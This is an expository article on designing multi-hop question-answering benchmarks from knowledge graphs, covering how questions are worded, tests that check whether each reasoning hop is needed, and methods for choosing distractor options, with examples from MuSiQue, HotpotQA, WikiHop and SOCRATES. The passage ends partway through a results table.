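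For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Replacing the name in the second question with the description from the first gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The same steps would turn "Who directed The Salt Road?" and "In which city was Ana Petrell born?" into "In which city was the director of The Salt Road born?"

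The same name can refer to two different people or places, so the team kept a pair only if a tagging program gave both mentions the same entity type, a Wikipedia search for each returned the same top result, and a model that links names to Wikipedia pages also matched them. Crowd workers then checked the remaining pairs and rejected 8%. Separate filters removed questions that a model could answer without making the connection.

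The workers also wrote the final wording. Trivedi and colleagues selected 17 people from 100 candidates and paid them 25 to 60 cents a question, or about $11,000 for 24,814 questions. Their wording is more natural than a program's would be, but it can also leave out steps. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" was written for a three-hop chain from Giles to Belfast to Northern Ireland to the pound sterling. The question doesn't mention Northern Ireland, and a model that links Belfast directly to the pound can skip that hop.

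### Having a language model write the question

A language model can write questions as fluently as crowd workers and is much cheaper. KNIGHT gives GPT-4o-mini a path through the graph, with a description of each entity, and the model writes the question, the key and three distractors. In "reverse" mode, the key is the entity at the start of the path. The same model then checks the item against the five criteria described earlier and discards it if it fails any.

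Amanlou and colleagues had subject experts audit 100 finished items from each of six datasets. The table shows how many items had each fault.

| Dataset | Grammar | Not exactly one correct key | Overlapping options | Key not supported by source | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, one hop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Biology, one hop | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Mathematics, one hop | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
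| History, three hops | 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Biology, three hops | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mathematics, three hops | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The paper reports that fewer than 5% of items have any flag, but its own counts contradict this, because up to 10 in 100 are flagged as off topic. The automatic check does help. Without it, the same pipeline produced 5 to 7 items per 100 with no single correct answer, and 14 to 42 that were off topic.

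The audit did not test whether a question needed all its hops, and some published examples don't need them all. One three-hop path runs from the Ottoman Empire to the First World War, the Central Powers and the Allied Powers. The question asks which major empire joined the war with the Central Powers against the Allies, so it names every entity on the path except the answer. Two of the distractors, the German and Austro-Hungarian empires, also fit the description. A two-hop biology question asks for an overview of medicine and biology, and its correct answer is "Medicine and Biology Overview".

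*Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) uses more safeguards. A program builds a graph of conditions that only one entity satisfies, and a model turns it into a question. Mechanical checks reject any question that contains a database identifier, the name of a hidden entity or the answer. A second model then checks that the question states every condition, asks for the right thing and reads naturally. Of 2,003 graphs, 1,498 produced an accepted question. A later pass to vary the openings changed 1,443 of these questions (96%) and removed none; a model checked each rewrite. Chenene and colleagues say they have no human estimate of how much meaning was lost in converting the graphs to text.

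Their own example suggests that some of it is lost. The question concerns a race in Monaco and identifies another driver, Nigel Mansell, through several clues. In the graph, Mansell took part in the 24 Hours of Le Mans, an endurance race, and Jos Verstappen also competed in endurance racing. The written question reduces this to "a driver from the same motorsport discipline as Jos Verstappen", which most readers would take to mean Formula One. Mansell raced in that too, so the answer is the same, and checking it would not reveal the change.

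In *ChronoQG* (2026), which generates questions about dated facts, a model's rewrites were on average 56.9% shorter than the template versions and kept 94.7% of the entities. Losing an occasional entity may be acceptable in a question with several names, but the Salt Road question has only one and can't be answered without it. The entity count also doesn't show whether the rewrites kept the relations.

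*OMNIA* (2026) looked at the simpler task of turning one triple into a sentence. With a short prompt, a language model changed the meaning of 38 of 500 triples. When told to keep each triple as it was, whether or not it was true, the model changed none. This instruction is especially important for invented or edited facts, which a model may otherwise correct.

Rewriting questions is useful because a system trained on templated questions can adapt to their wording. Dhankhar and colleagues trained a network to add facts to a language model, and had GPT-4.1 rephrase some of the test questions. According to their fitted curves, doubling the network's width reduced the error measure by about 7% on the original wording but only 2.5% on the rephrased questions. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from familiarity with the templates. The gap could also arise if some rephrasings changed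 a question's meaning, so it is hard to interpret without checking them.

The best compromise is to have a model paraphrase the templates before the program fills them in. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote ten versions of each task's conversation template, a program confirmed that every slot remained, and people checked the meaning and fluency. Because the slots are still empty, the model has no names to change. Automatic paraphrasers tested for *Theseus in the Graph* sometimes changed names, for example by expanding "John" to "John the Baptist". Paraphrases add variety but not independent items, since all versions of a question belong to the same question family.

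### Wording faults and how to find them

A program can catch many wording faults before anyone reads the questions.

Bad grammar is the easiest template fault to spot, but it is repeated in the questions the template produces. One of Ho and colleagues' templates begins "Which film whose director was born first", and their 62 bridge-comparison templates produced about 650 questions each on average. The builder should fill every template with a few entities of each type and run a grammar checker on the results. Someone should also read each template once, because grammar checkers miss errors. The checker Amanlou and colleagues used gave all their systems nearly perfect scores, but human auditors found up to two faulty items per 100.

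A *leaked name* can remove a hop or give away the answer. "In which city was Ana Petrell, director of The Salt Road, born?" needs only one fact because it names the director. The program should search each question for the names and aliases of the bridge entities and the key. It should also look for shared words, because a search for whole names misses cases like the 2WikiMultiHopQA question "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?", whose answer is John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter.

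Nested phrases can make it unclear which words belong together. In "What is the residence of the director of The Salt Road in 2019?", the date could apply to the residence or to the film. The builder can flag every template that has words after its slot, then move the date to the front ("In 2019, where did the director of The Salt Road live?") or reword the phrase so that the slot comes last. Putting the slot last also helps with phrases like "the language that [S] was written in", which become hard to follow once a long description fills the slot.

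Sometimes a question's wording doesn't match the relation behind it. The question about the director of Lilli's Marriage asks for a country, but its key is a nationality. To catch this, the program can compare the type of thing the question asks for with the type recorded for the key, and the printed answer with the entity's standard name. The type check would also catch a question that asks "in which city" when the database gives a hospital as the place of birth. It won't catch a wrong relation between two things of the right type. For example, one of the 28 rules infers that a child's father is the mother's husband, but the parents may never have married. For merged relations like this, the program should look for a direct triple, here a "spouse" link, and drop the question if there isn't one.

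Finally, a phrase can give away the answer by showing what type of thing the answer is. "In which city" does no harm in the Salt Road question, because all four options are cities. If the distractors were a person, a film and a year, a model could pick Lorvik without knowing anything about the film in the question. The same thing can happen in MegaWikiQA when "Who is" is combined with three entities drawn at random from the whole graph. The program should check whether each option fits the wording, and the builder should replace any that don't.

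## Checking that a question needs every hop

A model may be able to answer a question with part of the chain missing, even if the chain is true, the wording is clear and there is only one answer. Templates cannot rule this out, because it depends on what the model read in training and on any passages that come with the question. To check for it, the builder has to remove part of the question or its evidence and see whether models still answer correctly. These tests work best without the answer options, which can create shortcuts of their own.

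### Ways to skip a hop

The simplest shortcut is an association between the head entity and the key. If The Salt Road had its premiere in Lorvik, many web pages would mention the two together, and a model might answer "Lorvik" without knowing who directed the film. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example, a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The chain runs from Johansson to 1984 to the United States, but a model will have seen her name near "United States" many times for other reasons.

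A model can also guess the answer from the relation alone, without the head entity. If a third of the directors in the database came from Lorvik, a model could often be right by answering Lorvik, whatever the film. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen 2 72B who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born, 1921. It correctly named Albert Einstein, but it gave the same answer when they cut the prompt to "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to", which mentions no person or date.

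Sometimes the head entity's name reveals the answer. If the answer to a question about a film called Leaving Lorvik is "Lorvik", a search for words shared by the name and the answer would catch it. The same search would miss a question about the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located. The university's name shares no words with "The Star-Spangled Banner", but "Washington" reveals the country, so the question no longer needs the first hop.

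A single relation may link the head entity directly to the key. For example, Johansson was born in the United States, which is also the country that hosted the Olympics. The search for direct links described earlier finds this link if the graph contains it, but misses links stated only in text. If a biography names someone's grandfather, a model may need to remember only that sentence to answer a question built from two "father" triples.

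Benchmarks for systems that predict missing links in a knowledge graph have a similar problem. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that in the standard benchmarks, up to 98% of queries of some types reduce to simpler problems, such as predicting one link. According to *CQD-SHAP* (2025), 98.1% of the two-hop query-answer pairs need only one predicted link, because the system can look up the other. Gregucci and colleagues therefore built new versions of the benchmarks with 10,000 pairs of each kind.

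Finally, if the benchmark supplies passages, one of them may be enough to answer the question. Suppose a prompt contains ten passages and only one gives anybody's place of birth. A model can find Lorvik by looking for a birthplace, without checking who directed the film. One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects. Only one of its ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo, so a reader can find the answer, "pygmy chimpanzee", without the paragraph about the reserve.

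### Reading one paragraph or one sentence at a time

Two teams showed in 2019 how common this last shortcut was. HotpotQA gives each question two "gold" paragraphs, which contain the facts in the chain, and eight unrelated ones. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that could not combine these paragraphs. The model, based on the language model BERT, read each paragraph separately with the question, proposed an answer and estimated the probability that the paragraph contained no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph where that probability was lowest.

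The model scored 67.08 on token F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The best public leaderboard system listed for comparison scored 69.76, although on a different set of test questions. Cutting each question to five words, starting from the question word, lowered the model's score only to 52.13.

People could do it too. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one gold paragraph missing, leaving the one that contained the answer and the eight unrelated ones. The students scored 82.06, compared with 87.37 for another group who saw all ten paragraphs. The team then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why:

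| Finding | Questions |
|---|---|
| Needs both hops | 27 |
| Answerable in one hop because the other paragraphs are poor alternatives | 35 |
| Answerable from part of the question, whatever the other paragraphs contain | 26 |
| One sentence contains everything | 8 |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4 |

The 35 questions in the second row might need both hops if they came with better paragraphs, so Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that their model mistook for the source of the answer. The model's score fell from 67.08 to 46.84, but recovered to 60.10 when they trained it on questions with paragraphs of this kind. When they chose only paragraphs about the same type of entity, the score fell to 40.73 and recovered to 58.42 after training. Paragraphs that mislead one model may therefore still leave a shortcut that a newly trained one can learn.

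In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested whether a model could find the sentence containing the answer by scoring each sentence against the question without seeing the others. The sentence it ranked highest contained the answer for 57.2% of questions in HotpotQA and 66.1% in WikiHop, a multi-hop dataset built from a knowledge graph and Wikipedia documents. Picking a sentence at random would have succeeded 5.4% and 6.5% of the time, respectively.

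One HotpotQA question asks in which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The sentence that places the head office in Delhi shares so many words with the question that a model can find it without first identifying the bridge entity, The Oberoi Group. Finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and a sentence can contain several plausible answers, so these percentages probably overstate how many questions a model could answer from one sentence.

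These experiments show that a model could succeed without combining facts, but they don't measure how much the multi-hop models of the time did this. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) designed a test that works on any model. They use *disconnected reasoning* to mean reaching the answer by combining results from separate parts of the evidence, when no part has all the necessary facts and the results don't affect each other.

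For the Salt Road question, the test runs the model once without the passage about the film and once without the passage about Petrell. It keeps the answer the model was more confident in. If that answer is Lorvik, the model did not need the two passages together. With more facts, the test tries every way of dividing them into two groups. There are 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide k facts, so a two-hop question needs one comparison and a four-hop question needs seven. The model fails the test if any division lets it reach the answer.

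XLNet, a strong model at the time, scored 71.9 token F1 on HotpotQA. By this test, only 17.5 of those points required combining facts, about the same as for a much simpler model. Most of XLNet's gain over the simpler model therefore came from better disconnected reasoning.

### What the templates in 2WikiMultiHopQA guarantee

Ho and colleagues knew of the 2019 results when they built 2WikiMultiHopQA. They left out the kinds of comparison templates that Min and colleagues had found answerable in one hop, and they restricted which names each summary may mention, as described earlier. They believed their templates and pipeline guaranteed that the questions needed multiple hops.

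They then tested a single-hop model on the whole dataset with five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the questions and testing on the remaining fifth, until every question had been tested. The average token F1 was 86.7. About half of the questions compare two things, so guessing on those would get roughly a quarter of the dataset right, which explains only part of the score.

The model solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions, or 80%. Ho and colleagues put the solved questions in the training set and divided the other 37,728 equally among harder training questions, a development set and a test set. A single-hop model scored 55.9 on the resulting benchmark, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA, and they concluded that many of their questions required multi-hop reasoning.

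That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because they had filled the test set with questions that such a model had already failed. This made a low score likely, and 55.9 is not especially low. The templates guarantee that two triples lie behind each question, but not that a model needs both. That also depends on the other eight paragraphs and on regularities a model can learn from thousands of similarly worded questions. A model trained on the full training set also learns mostly from questions with a known shortcut.

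### MuSiQue's filters

MuSiQue (Trivedi et al.) removes shortcuts before assembling its questions, and explains why longer chains don't solve the problem. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, and can guess the last hop correctly with probability r without knowing the previous answer. If the hops are independent, working through all k of them succeeds with probability pᵏ, while the shortcut succeeds with probability r however long the chain is. A model therefore has a reason to follow the whole chain only if r < pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.7, working through two hops succeeds 81% of the time, which is better than the shortcut, but working through four succeeds only 66% of the time, which is worse.

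To keep r low, the team tested the two halves of every possible pair of questions separately:

- The first question must be hard to answer without its paragraph. In the Salt Road example, a model should not be able to say who directed the film from the question alone.
- The second question must be hard to answer when the name of the bridge entity is missing. The model gets "In which city was ___ born?", the paragraph about Petrell and nine others. If it finds Lorvik anyway, it doesn't need to know who the director is.

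The team trained pairs of models on part of the questions and tested them on the rest. They kept a first question if the models' average token F1 was below 50, and a second question if it was below 25, or below 75 when the models also failed to identify the right supporting paragraph. This kept 74.5% of the first questions but only 26.5% of the second ones, so most of the natural-looking pairs had a shortcut at the last hop.

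Trivedi and colleagues measured the effect of these filters by rebuilding the dataset without them. They also built a version that kept the filters but split the questions randomly between training and test sets. In the real dataset, the training and test sets share no single-hop questions, intermediate or final answers, or supporting paragraphs. The table gives the token F1 for a model that reads one paragraph and a model that reads all 20.

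| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph | All paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Final dataset | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Without the filters | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| With a random division into training and test sets | 85.1 | 87.3 |

Without the filters, reading all the paragraphs raised the score by only 1.4 points, compared with 10.3 in the final dataset. The comparison isn't exact, because a model had to word the questions in the unfiltered version. Dividing the questions randomly between the training and test sets weakened the dataset even more than removing the filters. A templated benchmark with a training set can have the same weakness. For example, if one of Petrell's films is in the training questions and another is in the test questions, a model can learn "Lorvik" from the first and reuse it for the second.

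The choice of unrelated paragraphs also affected the score. The one-paragraph model scored 41.7 when the team took them from all of Wikipedia, and 32.0 when the team took them from the supporting paragraphs of other questions so that the right paragraphs didn't stand out.

A stricter version of the dataset pairs each question with a copy that lacks the evidence for one hop. A model gets credit only if it identifies which copy is answerable and answers it correctly. On the test set, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best multi-hop model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The pairing catches a model that would answer "Lorvik" whether or not the passages identified the film's director.

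The filters missed some questions. When Trivedi and colleagues trained new models on the finished dataset and applied the filters again, 21% of the second questions and 12% of the first ones failed.

### Searching the training text

Removing passages doesn't help when a benchmark supplies none and the model has to answer from memory. Here the evidence is the training data, which most AI companies keep private. Yang and colleagues searched public text instead for their dataset SOCRATES.

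They started with fact pairs from Wikidata and chose relations whose combination people rarely write about, such as a person's year of birth and the Nobel laureate of that year. They removed cases like Johansson's, where another common relation leads to the same answer. To deal with revealing names, they asked two language models to guess a country from the name of a university or person alone, and dropped the case if either guessed correctly. They then used templates to turn the remaining pairs into about 100,000 test cases.

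Next they searched six public training collections, with roughly 4.8 billion distinct documents, for any that mentioned both the head entity and the answer under any of their known names. They dropped every case with a match, which left about 32,000. They also required the two entities in each single fact to appear together somewhere, so that a model could have learned each hop.

Removing questions with shortcuts accounts for only part of the reduction from 100,000 cases to the final 7,232. The last step also discarded some of the questions whose bridge entity is a year, because there were far too many of them. Even afterwards, 6,975 questions (96%) have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. Countries appear in the same documents as almost everything connected with them, so the search removed most of the country questions. A builder who filters this way should compare the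 mix of relations before and after, because the benchmark may end up testing a much narrower skill.

A last filter, which caught the Einstein case, runs during testing. The researchers make two cut-down versions of each question, one without the head entity and one without the whole description of the bridge entity. If a model answers the full question and either cut-down version correctly, they leave that question out of the model's score.

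Compositional Celebrities is an earlier set of two-hop questions about famous people. For 7,415 of its 8,693 questions (85.3%), the document search found the head entity and answer together in at least one document of a single collection. The share ranged from 20.5% for questions about a country's name in Urdu to 100% for questions about its capital. A shared document shows that a model could have learned the association, but doesn't show that it did. However, on a set built like SOCRATES but without the precautions, models' average success rate was about three times as high as on SOCRATES itself.

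The search can also miss documents in a private collection. As a check, Yang and colleagues took the questions with a country as the bridge entity and removed those whose head entity and answer appeared together in Google results. Success rates fell by only a relative 3% or so, averaged over the five models with enough questions left to measure. Yang and colleagues could search the actual training sequences for OLMo 7B because its developers have published its training data.

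### Removing evidence from current models

The models in the HotpotQA experiments had to find answers in the text, while current ones have also memorized much of Wikipedia. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the older benchmarks. They gave three models from 2026 (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) each question with all its passages, then removed the evidence for one hop at a time. As a control, they removed a similar amount of unrelated text.

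Their main measure, the *behavioural necessity rate*, is the share of removals that stop a model from giving an answer it had given correctly before. For n questions that the model answers correctly with all the evidence, it is

B = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) Σₕ (1 − dᵢₕ),

where kᵢ is the number of hops tested in question i, and dᵢₕ is 1 if the model is still right without the evidence for hop h and 0 if it isn't. If a model loses the Salt Road answer without the passage about Petrell but keeps it without the passage about the film, the question contributes one half.

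The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent. The last two datasets add false chains to mislead a model that takes shortcuts.

| Dataset | Necessity rate | Correct with all evidence | Correct with unrelated text removed | Correct with one hop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
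| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

A model that relied only on the last passage of every two-hop question would have a necessity rate of 50%. The rate for HotpotQA is 16.6%, so the models must often have answered correctly even without the passage meant to contain the answer. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, but memory is probably the main reason.

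*Hi-Q* (2026) also reports that, without any documents, GPT-4o-mini gave exactly the reference answer to 13.1% of sampled questions from MuSiQue, 23.1% from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 29.4% from HotpotQA. GPT-5 reached 25.0% on MuSiQue.

A model that remembers one of the facts can still combine it with the others. For example, it might remember that Petrell directed The Salt Road and read in the passage where Petrell was born. *Hi-Q* found that when GPT-5 wrote search queries, it often included bridge entities that no retrieved document had mentioned, which suggests that it was filling in hops from memory. A low necessity rate therefore shows that a benchmark is a poor test of reading, but not that models failed to combine facts.

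Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to make every hop necessary. They replaced the real entities with invented ones and, for each hop, added a complete false path to another answer. In the Salt Road example, this could mean adding that the film's producer was born in Tesk, so that a model has to use the word "director". The average necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%, and when given all the evidence, the three models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the questions correctly.

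They also tested the changes separately on 73 questions. The necessity rate was 23.3% for the originals, 57.9% after they had changed the names and rewritten the evidence, and 91.3% after they had also added all the false paths. Average accuracy was 94.9%, 93.0% and 82.8% respectively. So the invented names and rewritten evidence more than doubled the necessity rate while lowering accuracy by only about two points. This is good evidence for using invented facts when a benchmark is meant to test reading or combining facts rather than recall. However, questions about invented people in inserted sentences are less like the ones people ask.

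### Which tests to run, and in what order

The cheapest tests change only the question, so they should come first. The others apply to benchmarks that supply passages.

| Test | Salt Road version | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the head entity | "In which city was the director of the film born?" | The relations suggest a common answer |
| 2. Keep the head entity and remove the relations | "Name a city connected with The Salt Road." | The model associates the film with the key, or the name gives it away |
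| 3. Remove all the passages | The full question alone | The model remembers the answer or the facts behind it |
| 4. Give one passage at a time | The question with only the passage about Petrell, then only the one about the film | One passage is enough, perhaps with help from memory |
| 5. Remove one hop's evidence at a time | All the passages except the one about Petrell, then all except the one about the film | The model doesn't need that passage |
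| 6. Rename the entities and repeat test 5 | The same passages with new names for the film, people and cities | A shortcut in the passages, since memory can no longer help |

The builder should compare the result of the first test with the score for always giving the most common answer. If Lorvik is the correct answer to 300 of 1,000 questions, always answering "Lorvik" scores 30% without any information about the films. The fifth test needs a control like Tao and colleagues', because the change in the prompt may be enough to make a model fail.

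The prompt should also require a best guess, because a model that declines to answer may still have memorized the answer, and the test won't detect that. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), accuracy on MuSiQue without documents was close to zero, far below the figures in *Hi-Q*, but most models had replied "Unanswerable".

Each test also supports only a narrow conclusion. *DocHop-QA* (2025), a benchmark built from scientific documents, reports that a model scored poorly when given only the question, and concludes partly from this result that its questions require evidence from several documents. A low score on this test, the third, shows only that the model needs some document. The builder has to run the fourth and fifth tests to find out whether it needs more than one.

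Only the first two tests apply directly to a benchmark without passages. The builder can add a document search like the one for SOCRATES, or use invented facts. Discarding every question that a model answers from memory would be a mistake, because such a benchmark is supposed to test whether the model can recall two facts and combine them.

A question that passes all six tests may still have a shortcut, because the tests find only the shortcuts that the chosen models can exploit. A later model may remember more, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o-mini, or learn new patterns from the benchmark's own training set. A model could also combine clues that no single test isolates, such as a weak association with the film and a common birthplace. The builder should therefore publish the names of the models used for filtering and repeat the tests on the models that the benchmark will compare.

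## Choosing the wrong options

A model that has no idea where Petrell was born will pick Lorvik one time in four, but only if all four options look equally likely to it. If it can rule out two of them, it will be right half the time without knowing the answer. More generally, suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and on the rest it guesses among the m options that it can't rule out. Its expected score is

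k + (1 − k)/m.

If a model knows the answers to 40% of the questions (k = 0.4) and guesses on the rest, it scores 55% when it guesses among four options and 70% when it guesses between two. Distractors poor enough for the model to rule out two of them can therefore add 15 points to its score, even though it knows no more of the answers.

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed et al., 2026) measured how much models gain from elimination on existing benchmarks. It pooled the options from several questions about the same passage into one list, so five four-option questions gave a list of 20, and the model had to assign each question a different answer. Pooling should not lower the score of a model that recognises the right answers, provided that nothing else in the list fits, but it makes elimination harder because there are many more plausible options to rule out.

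On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 95.5% to 92.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The gap between the best and worst of the 11 models grew from 25 points to 46. Elimination had helped the weaker models most, so the ordinary format understated the differences between the models.

### Five ways to choose distractors

| Method | What the program picks | Salt Road example |
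|---|---|---|
| Random entities | Anything in the graph | Ivo Marsh, The Glass Year |
| Same type | Any other city | Tesk, Brenna, Port Amsel |
| Near the key | Cities a few links from Lorvik | Brenna, Port Amsel |
| Reasoning errors | The answer that a particular mistake would give | Port Amsel, Brenna, Tesk |
| Language model | Whatever the model suggests | Any plausible city, even one outside the graph |

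**Random entities** are the easiest wrong options to generate and are rarely correct by accident, but they are easy to rule out. In a control experiment, Eltahir and colleagues kept the lists at 20 options but replaced every wrong option with the correct answer to an unrelated question. Every text model then did at least as well on QuALITY as it had with the original four options, which included three wrong answers written for the question.

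**Distractors of the same type as the answer** prevent the simplest kind of elimination, which is ruling out options by type. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (2017) recommends them; for example, if the answer is a chemical element, the distractors should probably be elements too. The correct answers to other questions are a convenient source of distractors. *QASC* (2019), a set of science questions that each combine two facts, takes them from questions based on very different facts, so that they are unlikely to be correct. It keeps only those similar in length to the real answer, then uses a trained model to find the most confusing ones.

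Entities near the key in the graph are usually more tempting, because they belong to the same part of the world. Brenna is two links from Lorvik, through Petrell, and Port Amsel is three links away, through Petrell and the film. Tesk has no connection to Lorvik in the six example facts, so choosing nearby entities would miss it. Nearby entities are also more likely to be correct answers themselves.

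**Language models** can suggest distractors for any question, even when the graph has no good candidates. However, *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that different models' suggestions resembled one another and mostly differed from those people had written. If the key comes from a database and the distractors from a model, a difference in style could give the key away. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) asks the model for three distractors that each result from a different, named error. This makes the options more informative, but the named error may not lead to the distractor the model gives.

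### Options that identify the error

With a graph, the program can work out the result of each error. The Salt Road distractors come from three queries:

- Port Amsel is what a model might choose if it skips the director and looks for a city linked to the film.
- Brenna is the result of finding the right person but following the wrong relation, "residence" instead of "place of birth".
- Tesk is the result of following the right relations from the wrong film.

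Researchers have found similar errors in models' own answers. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) sorts models' written reasoning by whether it has too few hops and whether any hop is wrong. In an example from *NovelHopQA* (2025), a model follows a four-hop story about knights but names Sir Percival instead of Sir Galahad.

Another obvious error is to stop at the bridge entity and answer with it. The bridge entity here, Ana Petrell, would be a poor distractor because the question asks for a city. When the bridge entity and the key have the same type, as in a question about someone's father's father, the bridge entity is an excellent distractor.

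The benefit comes when the tester counts the wrong choices. Suppose that two models each answer 1,000 questions built this way, with these made-up results:

| Option chosen | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 700 | 700 |
| Skipped the bridge entity | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong relation | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong head entity | 100 | 250 |

Both models score 70%. Model A's results are what you would expect if it knew 600 answers and guessed blindly on the other 400. Model B seems to follow the relations but lose track of which film the question is about.

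The counts are evidence that Model B mixes up the films, but it might instead choose the wrong-film options because they are better-known cities. To check, the tester can ask about The Glass Year with the same four options, which makes Tesk the correct answer. A model that mixes up the films will often choose Lorvik, while one that favors Tesk will now be right. The program should also shuffle the options so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for a reasoning error.

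Exam researchers use similar counts to find ineffective distractors. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 514 questions from nursing exams. They counted a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 5% of students chose it, or if better students chose it more often than weaker ones. They found no functioning distractors in 12.3% of the questions and only one in 34.8%.

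The 5% rule doesn't work well for strong models. If a model is right 90% of the time, it chooses each of the three distractors only 3.3% of the time on average, so even good distractors would fail. A better measure is each kind of distractor's share of the wrong answers across all questions from the same template. If any kind is almost never chosen by any model, the builder should replace it.

### WikiHop: one search for documents and options

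WikiHop, by Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, was an early large dataset of this kind. Its questions have no sentence template. Each is a triple with the object missing, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, ?), and the model must find the answer by combining Wikipedia passages. The same search supplies both the passages and the options:

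1. Take a triple from Wikidata and hide its object. Discard it if the subject's own article states the answer.
2. Build a graph with articles on one side and entities on the other. An article links to every entity it mentions, and an entity links only to its own article.
3. List the possible answers. These are all the entities that appear as the object of the same relation in the training data, such as every country for "country". Leave out any other correct answers that Wikidata gives for this question.
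4. Search breadth-first from the subject, through chains of up to three articles.
5. Keep the possible answers that the search reaches as the options, and the opening paragraphs of the articles it visits as the passages. Discard the question if the search doesn't reach the correct answer.

For the Hanging Gardens, the search reaches the article on Mumbai, which mentions India, and the one on the Arabian Sea, which also mentions Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. All four countries become options. Questions have 2 to 79 options, with a median of 14.

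The method's main strength is that each distractor has its own trail of documents, so a model can't find the answer by looking for the only country in the text. BiDAF, a reading model that extracts its answer from the passages without seeing the options, got 54.5% right in one version of the test and 81.2% when Welbl and colleagues gave it only the documents leading to the correct answer.

The team also had to deal with two biases. The first was already in the source data, where some answers were far too common. Most "country" questions had the answer "United States of America", so they limited each answer to 0.1% of the dataset and left out articles about the United States.

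The search created the second bias by tying certain articles to certain answers. If the article on London was among the passages, the answer was probably the United Kingdom, whatever the question. For each article and answer, the team counted how often the article appeared in a training question with that answer. A method using only these counts could answer 74.6% of the questions correctly. The team then discarded every question containing an article-option pair with a count above 20, which cut the training set from 527,773 questions to 43,738.

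The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after filtering. For the last column, the team also replaced the option names with placeholders such as "MASK7", which changed from one question to the next.

| Method | Before filtering | After filtering | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article-answer counts | 74.6 | 36.7 | 7.4 |
| Most common answer for the relation | 41.2 | 38.8 | 12.0 |
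| Random option | – | 11.5 | 12.2 |
| BiDAF | – | 42.9 | 54.5 |

The filter removed much of the second bias, but choosing the most common answer for each relation was still correct 38.8% of the time. BiDAF scored only about four points higher, although it had access to the passages. Placeholders were a more complete fix: with them, the simple methods fell to about chance or below, and BiDAF improved. They also kept all the questions, so Welbl and colleagues relied on them for MedHop, a companion dataset about drug interactions that was too small to filter. Placeholders only work when the prompt supplies the facts, because a model can't have learned where MASK7 is during training.

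### HiddenPathQA: nearby options of the same type

Jo and Choi (2026), in *HiddenPathQA*, used a stricter method for 1,055 questions of two to six hops, drawn from Wikidata. The wording hides the chain. "Which condition could Andrew have due to family history?", for instance, stands for a chain through Andrew's father and grandfather. Each question has five options, built as follows:

1. Collect all entities within three hops of the correct answer.
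2. Keep those with the same Wikidata type. If the answer is a drug, the distractors must be drugs.
3. Remove any that lie on a path with the same meaning as the intended one, and pick three of the rest at random.
4. Shuffle these with the correct answer and add "None" as option E.

When the answer is a whole sentence, GPT-5 writes the distractors by replacing an entity in that sentence with a different one. For 13.7% of the questions in the benchmark, the program replaces the correct answer with a fourth distractor, so that "None" is correct.

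Jo and Choi also removed questions that could be answered in one hop. One asked what disease thalidomide can help with, and its chain ran through a protein and a gene to multiple myeloma. They rejected the question because Wikidata links the drug to the disease directly. They reviewed all the remaining candidates by hand and kept 1,055 of about 7,600.

They then tested Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-mini with the real names, and again with most names replaced by meaningless codes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

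| What the model had | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
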